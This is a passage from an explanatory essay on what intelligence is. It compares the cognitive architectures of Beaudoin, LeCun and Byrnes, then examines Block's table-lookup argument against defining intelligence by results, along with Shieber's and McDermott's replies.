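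Motives compete for a person's attention and for control of her actions. Beaudoin distinguishes a motive's intensity, how strongly it pushes her to act, from its insistence, how strongly it draws her attention. She may care a great deal about her pension and hardly ever think of it, yet be distracted by a buzzing phone that matters little to her. Filters hold some motives back, and management processes weigh others by their importance, their urgency, what they would require and how well they fit existing commitments. Beaudoin says that motives differ in kind as well as in expected utility, the average utility that a consistent chooser maximises in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Both can be right, since the theorem describes a pattern of choices without specifying the processes that produce them, which are Beaudoin's subject.

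In this architecture, an alarm mechanism detects a situation that needs quick reassessment and redirects processing before slower deliberation has finished. Self-reminding brings an intention back to mind when the person can act on it. Beaudoin points out that someone who makes excellent plans but never remembers them at the right time won't behave intelligently for long.

Beaudoin treats learning as a family of processes rather than a separate part. These processes can change what a person knows, notices and cares about, and how she manages her own thinking. Some of them improve others, as when a musician learns to design better practice sessions.

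### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out his design while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need enormous numbers of trials. His suggested answer is that people and many animals already have world models. A learner driver can work out that taking a bend too fast will end badly, without having to try it. The design has six modules:

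- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the senses.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module gives each actual or predicted state a single number for the agent's discomfort.
- The actor proposes actions and carries out the ones it settles on.
- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states, along with their costs.
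- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The cost module does the motivating. For a state s, the total discomfort is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which represent built-in drives such as pain, hunger and curiosity. LeCun insists that learning must never alter them, or the agent could drift towards bad behaviour. The TCⱼ come from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the same agent can emphasise speed in one task and safety in another.

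All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a planned action would change the final cost, and then adjust the plan to lower that cost.

### Crossing a busy road

LeCun describes planning as a cycle of seven steps. Suppose that a woman wants to cross a busy two-lane road and that her mind works as his design does. The configurator has prepared perception to pick out vehicles and ignore shop fronts. With invented numbers, the cycle might go as follows:

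1. Perception: she is at the kerb, and a van in the far lane is 40 metres away and moving at 10 metres a second.
2. Proposal: the actor suggests walking straight across, which takes five seconds.
3. Simulation: the world model predicts the situation second by second. After four seconds she is in the far lane, and so is the van.
4. Evaluation: the cost module charges 1 for each second before she gets across and 100 for a collision, so this plan costs 104.
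5. Planning: the actor looks for something cheaper, repeating the previous three steps for each new idea. Waiting five seconds for the van to pass and then walking costs 10.
6. Action: the actor carries out only the beginning of the plan, which is to stay where she is. The cycle then restarts with a fresh look at the road, so if the van stops for her she can go at once.
7. Memory: short-term memory stores the states and their costs. The critic later learns from them, and can come to rate stepping out in front of a van as bad without simulating the crash.

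LeCun acknowledges two difficulties even in this simple case. Setting off a tenth of a second later will change the cost either hardly at all or enormously, because she either meets the van or doesn't. The actor may therefore never reach the better plan through small adjustments, and may have to search through separate alternatives. The van might also turn off or speed up, so the world model has to represent several possible futures. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car ignores the stop sign.

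Planning like this occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can work on only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a reactive mode. Once the agent has planned many crossings, it can train part of the actor to go directly from what it perceives to the action that planning would have chosen. Several of these trained responses can run at once, and they leave the world model free, so the woman could cross a quiet street while planning dinner.

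### What researchers have built since 2022

In 2022 LeCun called hierarchical planning, which breaks a long task into shorter ones, "a largely unsolved problem". A team that includes LeCun has since built a system that plans this way, described in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using camera images. With a single world model, which predicts compact summaries of future images instead of the images themselves, the robot succeeded 18 per cent of the time. The team then stacked two more on top, each predicting further ahead. The top model plans a route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the target for the model below, and so on down to the one that moves the legs. This raised the success rate to 73 per cent and required less computing during planning.

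The higher levels retained the robot's location but lost the detail of its leg positions. Training produced this result without explicit instruction, because it encourages each level to keep what it can predict, and leg positions are hard to predict far in advance.

This is good evidence that organisation matters. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a hierarchy with the same data and training settings in which all the levels shared one kind of summary. With three levels, the version with separate summaries succeeded nearly twice as often in the maze. But a fourth level brought no further gain there, and the three-level system did badly at pushing a block into position, probably because the training episodes were too short.

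The system also implements only part of LeCun's design. The researchers give it each goal as a picture of the desired end state, and it has no equivalent of hunger or curiosity.

Other work makes the boundaries between modules less clear. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to do the jobs of both LeCun's world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and his actor, which proposes actions. Each job has its own branch, but both share the part that interprets images, and training on either job changes that part. Averaged over ten simulated tasks, the network reached the goal 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for an earlier system that learned only to predict and left the choice of actions to a separate search procedure.

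LeCun has also proposed a different list of parts. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides a learner into three systems, one that learns by observing (System A), one that learns by acting (System B), and one that switches between them (System M). A baby uses System A to pick up the sounds of her parents' language and System B to learn to walk. According to the paper, engineers currently do System M's work by hand when they choose the data and the order of training, and the finished model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. LeCun has left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

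### Byrnes's learner and teacher

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's division of the brain into two main parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do little that is useful at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and most of its rules are innate. It controls some reflexes directly and sends signals, such as rewards for food, warmth and play, that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

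The name "steering subsystem" is slightly confusing, because most of what Yudkowsky and Soares call steering happens in Byrnes's learning subsystem, which makes the plans. The steering subsystem mainly supplies the goals. On this theory, squirrels and humans have learning subsystems with largely the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

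It is hard to see how innate rules could respond to things evolution never encountered. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but her brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.

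Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. A baby laughs when tickled because her steering subsystem detects a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor gradually learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. As she grows up, these patterns become more abstract, and eventually a joke can make her laugh.

Several findings fit the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a region where flies learn associations. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy. But these findings would also fit other theories in which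 innate circuits train learned ones. The essay in Asterisk acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out the theory's details, and that testing them might require enormous brain-mapping projects.

### What alarms and innate signals would add

Suppose the woman has judged the gap well and is halfway across the road when a horn sounds. None of LeCun's six modules is specifically an alarm. His agent could jump back using a trained response, or notice the danger when the planning cycle next restarts. In Sloman's architecture, an alarm would interrupt whatever she was thinking about. Beaudoin adds that architectures can differ in where the alarm's signal goes. The signal might make her jump back, or interrupt management so that she stops thinking about dinner and looks for the vehicle. If it reached meta-management, she might also realise that she often reads messages while crossing, and decide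 to stop.

Beaudoin's other mechanisms also affect how a pedestrian crosses a road. Her wish to catch a train may be so insistent that it crowds out her concern for safety, even though she would say that safety was more important. If she meant to post a letter on the far side, a self-reminding mechanism has to bring this to mind when she passes the postbox. LeCun's configurator could handle some of this by changing the weights on different costs, but he left open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

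Byrnes's theory is more useful for explaining how she came to fear traffic. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem, quickly detects motion and threats. When she was a toddler, a van rushing past could have made her flinch before her cortex had identified it. A Thought Assessor would then have learned what came before the flinch, such as the sound of an engine or the sight of a gap between parked cars. Eventually, just thinking of stepping out would have triggered the warning.

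LeCun's critic similarly learns to predict innate reactions from the situations that lead to them. The main difference is that LeCun adds all the predictions into one number for discomfort, while Byrnes keeps separate predictions for fleeing, crying, getting goosebumps and many other reactions, so the steering subsystem can respond differently to each.

### Where each proposal draws the lines

| | Beaudoin, after Sloman | LeCun | Byrnes |
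|---|---|---|---|
| What learns | Many processes, which can change almost any part | Perception, the world model, the critic and the actor's trained responses | The learning subsystem |
| What deliberates | Management, with meta-management checking it | The actor, world model and cost module together | The learning subsystem, guided by signals from the steering subsystem |
| What motivates | Many competing motives, with filters and alarms | The cost module, with weights from the configurator | The steering subsystem, with help from Thought Assessors |
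| Counts as one part | None of these three jobs | Motivation | Learning and deliberation together |
| Counts as several parts | Learning, deliberation and motivation | Learning and deliberation | The many innate signals and their Thought Assessors |

None of the architectures described by Beaudoin, LeCun and Byrnes has exactly one part for learning, one for deliberation and one for motivation. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected roughly that definition of intelligence, so their objection doesn't count directly against these architectures.

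### The argument from processes

The case for the architecture view has three premises:

1. Two systems can get equal scores by different processes.
2. The process affects how a system fails, how it learns and how someone can repair it.
3. Some differences between minds consist in whether a mechanism is present, and can't be reduced to having more or less of something.

If these are true, scores leave out much of what people want to know about an intelligent system.

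Defenders of the capacity view can accept the claim about equal scores, which the two coin players illustrate. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* gives a similar example of two imagined systems that plan equally well, one by comparing possible futures and the other by relying on learned statistical patterns.

The process behind a result matters because two people with the same record can differ in ways the record doesn't show. Two people may have used the same crossing safely for years, one by watching the traffic and predicting where it will go, the other by walking when everyone else does. The follower is in danger when a crowd takes a foolish risk. If both move to a country where people drive on the other side of the road, the predictor mainly has to learn one new fact, while the follower may learn nothing. If the predictor starts having near misses, new glasses might help if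 the cause is misjudged distances, but not if it is recklessness.

Zhang and colleagues had to make a diagnosis of this kind when they moved from simulated scenes to videos of real robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects changed from one episode to the next. At first the system's plans scored zero, no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers concluded that its summaries of the images kept the background, which was easy to predict, and lost the arm. They then required the system to be able to work out each action from the summaries before and after it, and the plans became much better. They could see from the score that something was wrong, but they needed to understand the process to fix it.

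The premise about missing mechanisms needs qualifying. Beaudoin argues that a system that can schedule its own deliberation has a mechanism that is missing from one that deliberates only when prompted. Similarly, a mind without meta-management can't evaluate its own management, however good that management is. But having or lacking a mechanism can still make a difference of degree to results. Each version of Zhang and colleagues' system either has a second level or doesn't, yet success in the maze rose from 18 to 39 to 73 per cent with one, two and three levels. Another mechanism may also do the same job, and Beaudoin himself says that a calendar can take over some of the work of remembering what one meant to do.

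The premises strongly support the claim that architecture explains intelligent behaviour. They don't refute the mixed view, which combines this claim with a definition of intelligence by results. Similarly, an optician measures eyesight by whether people can read a chart, even though good eyesight depends on the lens, the retina and much of the brain, and two people who fail to read the same line may need completely different treatment.

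Beaudoin claims more than the mixed view does, but one of his remarks fits that view well. When distinguishing intelligence from rationality, he writes that "intelligence concerns what an architecture is capable of doing", and a defender of the capacity view could say almost the same.

### Objections to the lists of parts

Critics can point out that the proposed lists of parts differ. LeCun proposes six modules, Byrnes two subsystems, and Beaudoin three layers with many mechanisms inside them. LeCun's 2026 paper with Dupoux and Malik divides learning into three systems that don't match his earlier six modules. If intelligence were a particular organisation of parts, one might expect people who study it to agree on roughly what the parts are.

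These accounts differ partly because they describe different things at different levels of detail, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Beaudoin describes human-like minds, LeCun a machine that someone could build, and Byrnes the brain. According to the essay in Asterisk, Byrnes's broad picture overlaps substantially with LeCun's. Both include a learned model of the world that the agent uses for planning, and largely innate signals that determine what counts as a good outcome.

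Some of the disagreements are real, though. LeCun suggests that humans and animals have a single world-model engine, probably in the prefrontal cortex, which they reconfigure for each task. Byrnes places world-modelling in a much larger part of the brain. LeCun also treats the basic drives as unchangeable, while Beaudoin allows learning to alter a person's priorities and the standards she judges things by. So the proposals give much stronger support to the general claim that intelligence depends on organisation than to any particular account of that organisation.

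Beaudoin also concedes that "no definitive architecture of human-like intelligence yet exists". This is a more serious problem for a definition than for an explanation, since scientists often explain something partly before they can explain it fully. If intelligence is a certain architecture and nobody knows which, people can't use the definition to decide whether an unfamiliar system is intelligent, and would have to judge it by what it can do. LeCun also acknowledges gaps in his design, which he expected would take many years to turn into a working system.

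The lists are also based largely on humans. Beaudoin's includes social commitments, a memory of one's own life and a shared culture of writing and mathematics. An octopus has few of these, yet he credits it with extraordinary adaptability and says its control is organised very differently from a vertebrate's. A list based on humans could leave out whatever makes an octopus, or an unfamiliar machine, intelligent.

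Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give another reason not to take humans as the model. They argue that humans seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They propose judging an AI system by how quickly it learns new tasks, including useful ones that humans can't do. They favour world models as a promising route to fast learning but explicitly do not require any particular architecture. LeCun, one of the co-authors, therefore comes close to the mixed view, at least in this paper.

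A follower of Sloman can reply that he always meant the space of possible minds to include far more than human ones. On this reading, an octopus doesn't need the same parts as a human to count as intelligent, and researchers should find out what parts it has and how they work together. This answers the charge of human bias, but it doesn't settle which organisations count as intelligent, since a weather system also has many interacting parts. The obvious way to pick them out is by what they enable a system to do.

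### Splitting agency between systems

All three proposals put the parts inside a single agent, but the parts of agency can also belong to separate systems. To make a cup of tea, someone needs a goal, knowledge of where the kettle is, the ability to plan, and hands to carry out the plan. These may be too intertwined to separate in one person, but they are often divided between people. A company's management consultants may do the planning and provide much of the knowledge of its situation, while the company supplies the goal and carries out the plan. A doctor treating a patient in a coma does nearly everything except supply the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. At a school crossing, a child supplies the goal and does the walking, while the adult who stops the traffic watches the road and decides when to cross.

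AI could make such divisions more common. A navigation app already plans routes to any destination its user chooses, with no goal of its own. A more capable planner could do the same for a much wider range of goals. One system might make the plans, another check the situation and a third act, with software passing information between them.

A separate planner needs a lot of information about the goal and the situation, and passing this information between systems takes effort and loses detail. Good planning also includes deciding what to find out next, which depends on the goal, so parts that developed together may work better than parts from different sources. Separation could make the planner safer, since a planner with no goals of its own would have no reason to distort its advice, but developers may find it difficult to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some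 goals.

Beaudoin can accommodate much of this, because he already counts notebooks, calendars and AI tools as parts of a person's thinking when they rely on them closely enough. But "internal" then becomes a less useful word, because the organisation that explains why the child and the adult get safely over the crossing isn't inside either of them.

Any definition of intelligence that requires motivation also faces a difficulty. Suppose a planner produces excellent plans for any goal people give it but pursues none of its own. If an intelligent system must have its own motives, the planner isn't intelligent, although it might become part of an intelligent system when someone asks it for help. On the capacity view, we can judge the planner by how good its plans are.

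## Whether a machine could answer well without being intelligent

The capacity view counts good plans or answers in a system's favour even if they came from a very long list that other people wrote. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply, and argued that it isn't intelligent at all. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, but Block turned the idea into the best-known argument against judging intelligence by results alone.

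### The definition Block attacks

Block uses "psychologism" for the claim that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He means that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason, not cleverer than another system.

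Block strengthens the view that intelligence is a capacity judged by its results before attacking it. The simplest version of that view counts anything that passes Turing's test as intelligent, even if it passes by luck. It also relies on human judges, who may reject a machine that thinks well but in an unfamiliar style, or may be fooled by a program like ELIZA, whose inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judges. For the sake of argument, he grants that his opponents can define a sensible reply without relying on the idea of intelligence, although he doubts it.

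Block then replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. Someone who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, has no tendency to reply sensibly, but she could if her body worked or she chose to. An actor can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without having it. On the resulting definition, which Block attacks, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition applies the capacity view to conversation and is more careful than Turing's test.

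### The machine that looks up its replies

Suppose the conversation takes place by typing and lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed with a limited set of characters, so they could have only a finite number of conversations. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through them all and record those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. The machine only has to search the recordings. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Pruss (2024) uses similar finite sequences of questions and answers to argue that we can know in advance that a machine could pass Turing's test.

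McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. Block's machine will get the name right, although no part of it is designed to remember names, because every recording it can still use begins with this introduction and the programmers wrote the later lines to fit it. The programmers also don't have to guess what a clever judge might think of. Posting in an online forum as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that they write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces a judge could type, some of which will happen to describe a laser.

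The argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then whatever has this capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, at least for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is something other than this capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

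The programmers could prepare for a conversation of any fixed length, not just an hour. Block also extends the argument from conversation to everything a person does. An intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only a finite number of inputs, so programmers could in principle list every possible sequence of inputs and record a suitable movement for each. McDermott points out that the list would have to cover every physically possible course of events around a robot that used it, including a jet flying overhead or a visitor challenging it to ping-pong.

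### Borrowed intelligence and the relayed chess games

Block writes that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. But he thinks programmers might make a machine intelligent by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is, however much her parents did to produce it.

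A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But nobody would credit the radio with the capacity to reply, because the person has to hear each question first. Block's programmers never hear the questions and could all be dead before the test begins, so whatever capacity there is belongs to the machine.

Block uses a chess example to show that people already discount a performance borrowed from someone else. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. When the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move on the other board, then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first. He will always score one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws, which is astonishing for someone who may barely know the game. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story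 was true. Anyone who learns how Jones does it will stop thinking that he is a genius.

The capacity view can explain this without referring to what goes on inside Jones. If one of the grandmasters goes home, Jones can't keep up the performance, so he never had the capacity to play well on his own. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. The program would fail a single test. Block's machine is harder to dismiss because it needs nobody else while it is running.

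In a footnote, Block says he judges the machine unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it echoes other people. If a cosmic accident produced a machine with the same recordings, it would echo nobody, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. It would lack "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles, though he admits that he can't say much more. He doesn't think he needs to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

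That comparison will persuade people who are as sure about the machine as they are about paper clips. Most seem to be, since McDermott writes that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with it. But people can easily agree without appreciating how large the machine would have to be.

### Counting the conversations

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

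(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Five sentences can follow one another in 10⁷⁵ ways and six in 10⁹⁰, so even a machine that could store a whole conversation on a single atom would run out of atoms within three exchanges.

Much of this storage is unnecessary. The programmers need only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so Block also describes a version in the form of a tree, which branches at the judge's turns but not at the machine's. If the judge has 50 of the 100 turns, the tree has

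(10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰

complete branches. This still passes 10⁸⁰ at the judge's sixth question. McDermott allows longer messages, of up to 500 characters, and estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn, even after confining the judge mostly to common words.

Block replies that his argument works even if nobody could build his machine. The definition is supposed to specify what intelligence is, so an imaginary exception is enough to refute it. Similarly, someone who defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone would be wrong even if every married man happened to live with his wife.

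He also suggests ways something like the machine might exist. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the recordings could fit inside a head. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has only 850 words. And since ordinary people get bored, misread questions and ramble, a machine might match most of them with a smaller tree and a set of tricks like ELIZA's.

Even if a smaller vocabulary, such as Basic English, left only a million sensible sentences, the tree would still pass 10⁸⁰ at the fourteenth question. Tricks for shrinking the tree raise a different problem because, as McDermott puts it, "one man's tricks are another man's trade". An obvious one is to store the judge's name and insert it wherever a reply needs it, so that the same branches work for a judge named Pradeep and a judge named Michio. This removes the need for a vast number of recordings, but it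 also gives the machine a small working memory. Anyone who added enough such devices to fit the tree into the universe would have done a great deal of AI research, and it would no longer be obvious that the resulting machine was as stupid as a toaster.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but he uses statistics and physics to work out what a judge could conclude from a real test.

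The statistics resemble throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of several hundred darts land on red, more than half of the board is almost certainly red. Suppose that a system replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of k conversations picked at random. The chance of this happening if the system could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is below

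e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges don't pick their questions at random, but Shieber notes that choosing questions in the light of earlier answers can make mistakes even rarer.

A machine that relies purely on memory can handle half of all conversations of a given length only if it has stored replies for about half of them. A judge can therefore rule out memorisation by making the test so long that no memory could be large enough. To find out how long that is, Shieber makes these assumptions:

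- The machine can store one bit in every cube of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Trying to store anything on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole.
- It can use all the space that could have affected it since the big bang, which is less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
- English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely conversations.
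- People speak at about 200 words a minute.

The first two assumptions give a memory of 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁶⁴, the machine would run out of memory after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that the machine has to fetch its replies, and that no signal travels faster than light. Most of the universe is therefore too far away to be any use as a memory. His calculations give the following limits:

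| Memory available | Longest test the machine could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole accessible universe, with instant access | 37 seconds |
| Only what light can reach in time | 27 seconds |
| The same, with the stricter storage limit that physicists derive from surface area | 18 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with one bit in each of the tiny cubes | 23 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | Under 6 seconds |

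More memory hardly helps, because doubling it adds only one character. If the universe were ten times older, the machine would last another 0.6 seconds. These times depend on how fast people talk, so a word count may be more useful, and 27 seconds is about 90 words. If only the judge's words count, as in the tree, replies of similar length would bring the conversation to about 180 words. A slow typist might take several minutes over that, but the machine still couldn't come close to lasting an hour.

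Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid. He is right that it fails as a practical worry, because the universe couldn't hold enough stored answers for a system to pass a long, unrestricted test by memory alone. But that physical limit doesn't settle what intelligence is, and Shieber agreed in his earlier paper that Block was right in principle. McDermott reports a similar point from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who hold that a memorising machine matters only if Turing meant to define thinking, and find no evidence that he did.

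The calculation also applies only to pure memorisation. A system could keep answering well for much longer by combining a large store of text with shortcuts that usually work, as language models sometimes do.

### Whether the table could be intelligent

McDermott disputes the premise, obvious to most people, that the machine isn't intelligent. He begins by asking where the recordings came from. Suppose a team of actors improvises Aunt Bertha's replies as the judge types. Now suppose they prepare replies in advance to everything he might say next, then to everything he might say in his next two turns, and so on for the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he thinks a table made this way should be disqualified, just as a radio relaying their replies would be.

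But a table could also come from a program. Suppose that psychologists have written one that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass the test. McDermott thinks we have to leave this possibility open, because anyone who denies that a program could ever model a mind has no need of Block's argument. The program repeats a cycle in which it reads a message, updates its store of beliefs and replies. McDermott shows how to rewrite it mechanically:

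1. Create a separate branch for each message that the judge could type.
2. Within each branch, where the message is now fixed, work out the reply and the updated beliefs in advance and write in the results.
3. Do the same for the next message in every branch, and continue until the hour runs out.

At the end, only a gigantic list of instructions remains, each giving the reply to one sequence of messages. This list is equivalent to Block's table. The belief that Bertha's husband is called Herb, once an entry in the program's memory, is now found only in the huge number of branches where the machine answers "Herb". None of the steps changes the program's replies, and compilers, which prepare programs to run on a computer, routinely make small changes of this kind to speed programs up. McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent, and thinks there is no plausible answer.

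A change can be important even if there is no clear line where it happens, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. The second step also looks very much like doing the model's thinking for it. To work out what Bertha would say to a particular message, the rewriting process has to go through whatever the model would have gone through, and it finishes before the judge arrives. McDermott says the rewriting is mindless. But if a table that records thinking actors only transmits their thoughts after a delay, it is hard to see why a table that records a thinking program should be different.

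The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare Block's machine, which answers by searching a table of replies, to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that the search routine is the wrong thing to compare with a person, because it is only a tiny part of the machine. The rest is a table larger than the universe that contains a suitable reply for every situation. This objection doesn't show that the table thinks, but it should make people less confident that it doesn't, and Block's argument depends on that confidence.

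### Whether the fault lies in what the machine says

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. On this account, there could be chaos inside a speaker, as Wittgenstein held, and this would make no difference to psychology.

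The machine has no information about events after the programmers finished, and it has no replies once the hour is over. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that people would eventually run out of replies too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. Judges who compared notes would also find that the tree version always gives the same replies to the same questions, but McDermott points out that any physical system would repeat itself if someone could reset it after each conversation.

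A critic might say that people stop talking only because something interferes, such as boredom or death, while the machine stops because it runs out of recordings. Block accepts that this may be a real difference. But to state it, he says, the critic has to describe what a person would do if she had unlimited memory, wanted to go on talking and received no emotional signals to stop. This description separates her memory and motivation from her ability to use language, which is already a claim about how she works inside.

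Block's programmers can make the machine's replies as much like a person's as they please within the time limit, so any fault in its behaviour must show up in conversations that go past the limit, which it was not designed for. A defender of the capacity view can reasonably count those conversations too, because the view concerns success across situations, not only in the first hour. The programmers could respond by preparing for a whole human lifetime, but the machine would then be even harder to imagine.

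### Limits on memory as part of a definition

Another way to exclude the machine is to limit the resources an intelligent system may use. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow exponentially, where each extra step of a task multiplies the work, perhaps by ten. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this idea against Block in 1978. Under the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without such growth. In Shieber's version, the memory a system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

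Multiplication shows how a limit on memory can rule out answering by lookup. A table of products for every pair of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. For four-digit numbers it has 81 million, and for eight-digit numbers about 8 quadrillion. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and work for all of them. So if a machine with one page of memory reliably multiplies eight-digit numbers, it can't be looking up the products, although this doesn't tell us which method it uses.

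Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment has conceded his case, because the definition now includes a condition on the system's internal processing. He is right, but they have conceded little, because a limit on memory doesn't require learning, deliberation, motivation or any other particular part. Similarly, a school that bans textbooks from an exam limits how pupils can produce their answers, but the examiner still marks only what they write.

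Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends only on what an agent does, so an agent that looked up its actions would score as highly as one that always chose the same actions by thinking. Chollet's measure, by contrast, counts built-in knowledge against a system, and Block's machine relies entirely on such knowledge.

Block also doubts that the amendment works. If it forbids every method whose demands grow exponentially, it may exclude people, whose brains perhaps only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. If it requires only postponement, some variant of his machine might qualify. Shieber's figures largely remove this worry for variants that use only memory, since such machines could not postpone the explosion for even a minute.

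Finally, Block describes machines that the amendment would not rule out. One predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another by applying a complete theory of your psychology. Neither needs a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block suggests that they still wouldn't be thinking, because they would only be calculating what a thinker would do. This is much less convincing than the original example, because a machine that works through every stage of someone's reasoning does the rich information processing that the table was supposed to lack. Block called this part of his case incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far.

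### Martians and the scope of the argument

Block accepts that intelligent beings may work differently from people. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, contribute to their journals and enjoy their films. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two species have very different mental mechanisms. The difference might be like that between a machine that reasons directly with English sentences and one that first translates them into a logical notation, which takes a lot of work but makes the reasoning simpler. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this discovery that the Martians weren't intelligent.

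If his argument succeeds, it rules out at least one way of producing behaviour as intelligent, but it doesn't require any other. He doubts that all intelligent behaviour depends on a single kind of processing, or that all unintelligent imitators have an interesting kind of processing in common. So the argument doesn't favour LeCun's six modules, Sloman's layers or any other list of parts. It gives some support to the more general idea that intelligence requires some internal organisation, since a search routine with a long list has very little. But "richness" is too vague a standard for deciding how much organisation is enough.

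Block's argument challenges the capacity view as an account of what thinking is. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are only choosing a label for whatever does the work of intelligence. They could use that label for Block's machine without contradicting him, because they wouldn't be saying that it thinks.

Block considers people who might adopt a results-based definition because it would be useful in science. He replies that nobody had offered the slightest reason to expect this, and that behaviourist psychology suggested the opposite. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that a machine's effects on the world depend on what it can do. If an impossibly large table contained the design for a new drug, the drug would work just as well as one a chemist had thought of.

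## What comparisons with engines and cars show

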